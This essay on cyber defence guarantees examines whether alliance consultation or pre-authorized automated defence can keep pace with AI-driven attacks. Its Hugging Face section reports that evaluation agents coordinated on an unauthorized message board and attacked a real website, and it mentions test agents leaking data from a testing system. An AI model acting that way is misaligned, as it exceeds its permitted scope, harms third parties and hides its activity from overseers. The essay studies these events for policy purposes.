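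This was a fairly easy target. The models started with access to the network, no one was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore built a better-protected network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, 2026, it announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of it in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, with the latter costing $168 per run. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for the newer model, which may be the time of a single run.

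Zero Energy still lacked a security team, human or AI, that could respond to the intrusion. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, some standard Windows protections were missing, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

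Other tests suggest that defenders may have some chance of detecting such attacks early. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a private company that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding and exploiting flaws but hardly better at evasion (52 percent versus 51 percent). Astra also did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

The institute also measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability, counted in the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate it would grow about sixfold in a year, and later models have exceeded the trend. The measure tracks how much a model can do alone rather than how fast it works, but it still matters for timing because an attacker whose model needs no supervision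 doesn't have to wait for a human to approve the next step.

Security vendors describe faster attacks. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* relays reports from two of them, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, and from the NCSC about attackers whose AI agents adapt to resistance, "sometimes within minutes". Vendors benefit from alarming their customers, and an agent that adapts within minutes may still need days to finish an attack. The reports also mention that these attacks can produce telltale bursts of activity.

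A breach in Canada in November 2026 gives some idea of the pace of attacks outside the laboratory. On November 25, the foreign ministry learned that intruders had breached its online system for export permits, apparently with AI tools. The ministry had the system working again by November 28 and disclosed the breach on November 30, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026) reports that the government had not said at that point who the attackers were. Canada could repair the system without naming them, but the repair could not make stolen documents secret again. The breach affected 4,600 people and organizations and 125,000 documents, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached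 Canada's military export system, government says*.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations likely attacked Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and data. The attack ran from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not discover its agents' likely role until July 20, a week after the attack ended, according to the technical report it published in August.

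OpenAI was much better placed to find the culprit than a government investigating a foreign attacker. It was running the agents, so it could examine their activity without breaking into anyone's network. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported extensive activity, with about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them joining the attack. OpenAI has said that Astra, then its upcoming model, was not involved, so agents could do this without the company's most capable system.

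OpenAI took even longer, up to 55 days, to discover the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. Good monitoring can shorten such delays. On July 28 the AI Security Institute discovered an incident involving its own test agents because its security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its testing systems.

The Hugging Face case means that a recipient's guarantor, even if honest, may be unable to identify an attacker on its own territory until the attack is over. The guarantor could spend the week of the attack sincerely denying any American involvement, or suspecting one of the recipient's neighbors.

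### A timeline with and without consultation

Suppose an attacker's AI enters the network of a recipient's power company and tries to cause a blackout. The following assumptions are invented, though the test of GPT-6.2 Astra and NATO's decision in 2001 suggest the rough size of two of them:

- The attacker needs 16 hours from entry to blackout.
- The recipient detects the intruder after 6 hours.
- The two governments consult for 24 hours.
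- The guarantor's engineers then need 4 hours to connect to the network and stop the attack, while an automated defense that is already installed needs 1 hour.
- The guarantor only defends the network, so nobody has to attribute the attack first.

| Step | Human consultation | Automated response authorized in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Attribute | 0 hours | 0 hours |
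| Consult | 24 hours | 0 hours |
| Act | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Total | 34 hours | 7 hours |
| Compared with the 16-hour attack | 18 hours too late | 9 hours to spare |

With human consultation, the governments would have to decide in less than 6 hours for the engineers to succeed. This is possible, since an American president can decide in an hour if the right officials are available. An AI assurance with a single guarantor could work faster than NATO in this respect, because the guarantor does not have to persuade 31 other governments.

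The 4 hours for the engineers may be too optimistic, though. An attacker that can run an AI system cheaply can attack many countries at once, and they will all ask for the same experts, such as US Cyber Command's hunt forward teams.

Authorization in advance would stop this attack, but it removes only the delay for consultation. If better AI cut the attack from 16 hours to 5, the automated defense would also fail, because the recipient would not notice the intruder until the sixth hour. The guarantor would then have to improve detection, since an agreement about who may make which decisions would not make up for late detection.

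### What it costs to authorize a response in advance

An automated defense could cut infected computers off from the network, or it could attack the computers the intrusion seems to come from. Cutting computers off is safer because mistakes mostly stay within the recipient's networks and engineers can often reverse them. But a system that wrongly disconnects a power station's controls could itself cause a blackout. Automated disconnection also requires deep access that a guarantor could misuse.

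Automated retaliation is far more dangerous because the system may hit the wrong target. Suppose 1,000 alarms in a year look like attacks by a particular state, but only 10 are real. A system that classifies 99 percent of both real and false alarms correctly would retaliate about 10 times for real attacks and about 10 times for the 990 false alarms, so about half of its victims would be innocent. During the Hugging Face attack, such a system might have struck computers in the guarantor's own country.

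People have made fatal mistakes with automated defenses even when they made the final decision. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The soldiers had about a minute to decide. A cyber defense that gave a human a minute to approve a counterattack would offer similarly little protection against error.

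A state hit by mistake may also retaliate. If its defenses are automated too, each side's system could treat the other's response as a new attack, and the two might attack each other several times before either state's leaders heard about the first strike. A third state could deliberately start such an exchange by making its own attack look like a rival's.

Governments would also lose political control, because automated retaliation would take away each ally's right under Article 5 to decide for itself how to help. Someone would also have to write into the software the kind of precise threshold that NATO refuses to publish.

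NATO authorizes limited responses in advance when it polices its airspace. Fighter jets on alert can take off within minutes to identify an unknown aircraft, without a meeting of the North Atlantic Council, but they normally just observe and escort it. An AI assurance could follow the same principle. The guarantor's system could immediately block intruders and isolate computers inside networks the recipient had chosen, but any action outside those networks would need an order from political leaders.

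### Help that does not have to outrun the attack

Punishment can wait until investigators know who was responsible. In October 2020, the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, more than three years after NotPetya broke out. An attacker that expects to be punished eventually may decide not to attack, however fast its AI is. But the penalties have been mild. NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026) denounced Russia's "persistent malicious cyber activities" in July 2026, a year after a similar statement. No penalty will deter a runaway AI agent that does not care about being punished, or a state that expects its attack to leave nobody able to punish it.

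Help with recovery can also come after the attack, and the guarantor can prepare for it by storing backups and spare equipment. The European Commission detected an AI-assisted attack on October 22, 2026 and had restored most of the affected applications by November 19, so outside help could still have been useful in the second or third week of such a disruption. A recipient can also test the promised help before needing it. At a conference in November 2026, a senior NATO official, Jean Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, called for realistic exercises of "surge support and continuity", according to The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026). He also wanted allies to be able to cope if they lost their AI tools.

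NATO can also be slow to decide, so counting slow decisions only against an AI assurance would be unfair. In late 2026, after three Russian cruise missiles came down in Poland, the alliance sent a surveillance aircraft but could not agree on the other equipment Poland wanted. Romania's foreign minister proposed that countries facing hybrid attacks, which mix methods such as sabotage and hacking, coordinate among themselves when the alliance cannot reach consensus (Cotidianul's *Ce înseamnă coordonarea statelor NATO vizate de atacuri hibride*).

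The sixth premise is therefore weak for NATO's cyber pledge as well. The allies can tolerate this because each has its own defenders for the first hours of an attack. A recipient could keep its own security teams too, but they might have to use weaker models against attackers who have frontier AI.

AI can also help defenders before an attack begins. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that AI could let defenders find flaws, detect intruders and make repairs at machine speed. A repair made in advance closes the route however fast the attacker moves. NATO is already using OpenAI's models to look for flaws. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the software's maintainers confirmed 95 percent of the flagged issues they assessed. NATO's spending on cyber defense has also risen tenfold, according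 to an official cited in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* (DiMolfetta and Konkel, 2026).

Defenders may not keep up. CSIS acknowledges that the strongest results for AI-enabled defense still come from controlled tests and pilot projects, and that attackers may move faster until organizations widely adopt such defenses. The NCSC now advises organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, which many will find hard. The AI Security Institute's experience is more encouraging for recipients. It tried several frontier models on its own systems and got findings worth patching from all of them, and it expects any recent language model to be useful for this. A state that stays behind the frontier could therefore find and fix many flaws without its guarantor.

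A promise to consult once an attack has started and then stop it is of little use to the recipient unless the governments can decide within hours. Authorizing action inside the recipient's networks in advance can make the promise useful there, if detection is fast enough, but automated retaliation is too risky to be a sensible substitute. Fast attacks weaken other promises much less, such as promises to help fix weaknesses beforehand, help with recovery afterwards, or eventually punish a state that can still be hurt. A guarantor can also still keep a negative assurance, which only requires it not to attack, but if it decided to break one, it could finish its attack before anyone had time to object.
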